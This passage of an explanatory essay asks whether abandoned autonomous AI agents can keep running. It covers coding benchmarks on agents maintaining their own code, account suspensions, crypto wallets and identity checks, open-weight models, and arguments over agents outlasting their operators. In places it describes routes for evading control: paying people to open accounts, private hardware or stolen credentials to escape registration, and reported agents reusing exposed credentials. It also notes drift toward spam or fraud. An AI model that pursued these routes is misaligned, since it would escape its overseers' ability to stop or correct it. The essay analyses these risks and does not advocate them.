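An agent that looks after a program for years has to build on its own earlier repairs. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks based on real projects, each covering an average of 233 days of development. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without ever breaking something that had worked before. Only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. Newer models scored higher overall than older ones from the same company.

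In *SWE-Chain* (2026), agents upgraded Python packages through successive releases, each time starting from the version they had produced before. On average, they met 44.8% of the new requirements, as measured by tests, and the best agent met 60.8%. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites a similar experiment by Deng and colleagues, in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38% when agents built on their own code across 98 milestones.

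*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) is the most detailed study of why this happens. It gave ten models 280 chains of 20 coding requests. Each request began in a new conversation with the code left from the previous one, and nobody told the agent whether its work was correct.

The models completed 95% of individual requests, but only 51% of the chains ended with everything working. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 66.7% of the chains. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke something that had been working. The study did not include the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

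A 5% failure rate per request is enough to explain much of this. If failures are independent, the chance of completing 20 requests without one is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The models finished 51% of chains, 39% without a mistake and 12% after making mistakes and repairing the damage.

The main cause was mistakes that the agents did not notice. Requests that built on one of these mistakes failed about twice as often. When the earlier code was correct, the agents' own code was almost as good a base as code written by humans. But when the models were asked to review whether finished work was correct, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

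One failure message, followed by one chance to repair the work, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. An unattended agent gets a similar message when a failure produces an error. If the weather company rejects a request, for example, the agent can detect the problem and try again. If a temperature is wrong, the agent gets no such message unless a reader complains and the agent can receive the complaint.

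Twenty requests are also far more than the 2.6 potentially fatal changes expected for the weather bot over five years. The chains are a better guide to agents that keep rewriting themselves, such as the fully self-sovereign agents Qu and colleagues describe. Such an agent would undo any change that made things worse, but Qu and colleagues acknowledge that reliable self-modification is still an open problem and that attempts at self-improvement can damage existing abilities.

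### Suspended accounts and identity checks

Technical skill helps an agent much less when a company has decided to stop serving it. The agent that publishes as samiopenlife wrote regularly on the developer site dev.to for about 30 days before the site banned its account without explanation. Its API key stopped working. It moved to Zenn, a Japanese site for programmers, which also suspended it without giving a reason. Limits on a third site, Qiita, made posting impractical. All of this happened within the agent's first 40 days.

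A software fault usually produces an error that the agent can investigate, but a ban with no stated reason gives it nothing to correct. The sites may have objected to automated writing, the number of posts or something else, and only their staff could reverse the decision.

Losing two of three accounts in 40 days is a very high rate, about six losses per account per year even if all three were open the whole time. One agent's report of its own experience can't establish a typical rate, and an agent that posts constantly is more likely to be banned than one that only reads forecasts. Even at a tenth of that rate, though, an account would have only a 5% chance of lasting five years.

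An AI agent can hold a cryptocurrency wallet without passing identity checks. The wallet may be one of its most durable possessions, since Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for more than a decade. A bank account is harder to get because banks must check identity. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, soniafpearson writes that AI agents can't legally own assets, and that letting them satisfy banks' identity rules in their own name would need major changes to regulation.

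An agent could pay a person to open accounts for it, as soniafpearson points out. The agent would then depend on that person. If they lost interest, closed the account or let their card expire, the agent would be in the same position as an ordinary abandoned program.

### What an open-weight model solves

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. An agent that keeps a copy isn't affected if a provider retires the model or changes its settings, or if the agent loses its account with an AI company. The model will also behave the same way as long as the software around it doesn't change.

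In the earlier calculation, this would remove the model's 10% yearly risk and raise the bot's chance of lasting five years from 28% to 48%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the server. The agent still has to rent a machine, which the hosting company can suspend, and a model capable of difficult repairs usually needs a much more expensive machine than a weather script does.

An open-weight model may be less capable, but not necessarily by much. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model, completed 51.1% of the chains in Cuadron and Gupta's study, which equalled the average of the ten models but was well behind the best. A model that is never updated also becomes more out of date as software changes. It can read new documentation, but in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, even models with documentation wrote code that failed to run about a third of the time. Replacing the model with a newer one would help,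 but that is another change that could go wrong.

Owning the hardware would also remove the need for a hosting company. Somebody would still have to pay for electricity and an internet connection and replace broken parts, so this works best for an agent that someone is willing to host, and such an agent is no longer abandoned.

### Can an agent outlast its operator?

Qu and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn money, copy itself and adapt could keep running after its operator loses interest or disappears. They see account suspensions and policy changes as reasons for developers to make agents less dependent on any one company. They answer the objection that cloud companies and governments could stop such agents by arguing that central control "affects prevalence, not existence".

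That reply is a large concession, because if control makes such agents rare, most abandoned agents will still stop. Qu and colleagues are mainly concerned with danger, and a few surviving agents could matter for that. But what usually happens to abandoned agents depends on how common the survivors are.

The opposing view is that agents need things that only identifiable businesses sell, above all computing power. In an essay, soniafpearson discusses a system in which agents would have to register before they could rent it. Companies could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, treating them like ships without a nationality, a comparison soniafpearson takes from the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan. No such system exists yet. soniafpearson accepts that private hardware, companies that ignore the rules and stolen credentials would leave gaps, but expects operating outside the system to become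 more expensive as more companies join.

An agent's activity also attracts attention. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents apparently built by OpenAI had reused exposed credentials. Independent researchers traced the agents through messages and edits they had left on public websites. These agents had not been abandoned, but an abandoned agent would have the same difficulty staying hidden. Comatose servers can last for years partly because they do nothing anyone would notice, whereas an agent has to find customers, publish work and open accounts.

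### When the agent survives but its task does not

An agent that keeps itself running may stop doing what its owner wanted. By day 79, the website that samiopenlife had built for other agents had two agents and 18 articles. The agent described this work as groundwork for future income, but it was very different from building bots for clients.

Pressure to earn can cause more harmful drift. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for steady income may discover that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. Its goal could stay the same while its methods changed. They think training agents to respect laws and ethical limits would reduce the risk but not remove it.

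The weather bot could drift from its original purpose without doing anything illegal. Suppose the hobbyist told an agent to publish the forecast and pay its own bills. If the forecast earned nothing, the agent might spend more of its time on paid tasks and check the weather less carefully. It could eventually cover its bills with this other work while publishing a poor forecast.

Even an accurate forecast can become useless, because its readers may have left the social network, or the hobbyist may have moved away from Leeds and started using another service. A script can't detect that nobody needs its output any more. An agent could look for signs, such as a page with no visitors, but it would stop only if its instructions allowed it to.

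Repair also weakens some of the rules that now catch neglected programs. An agent that regularly updated its own code might never trigger GitHub's inactivity rule, even if no human had looked at the project for years.
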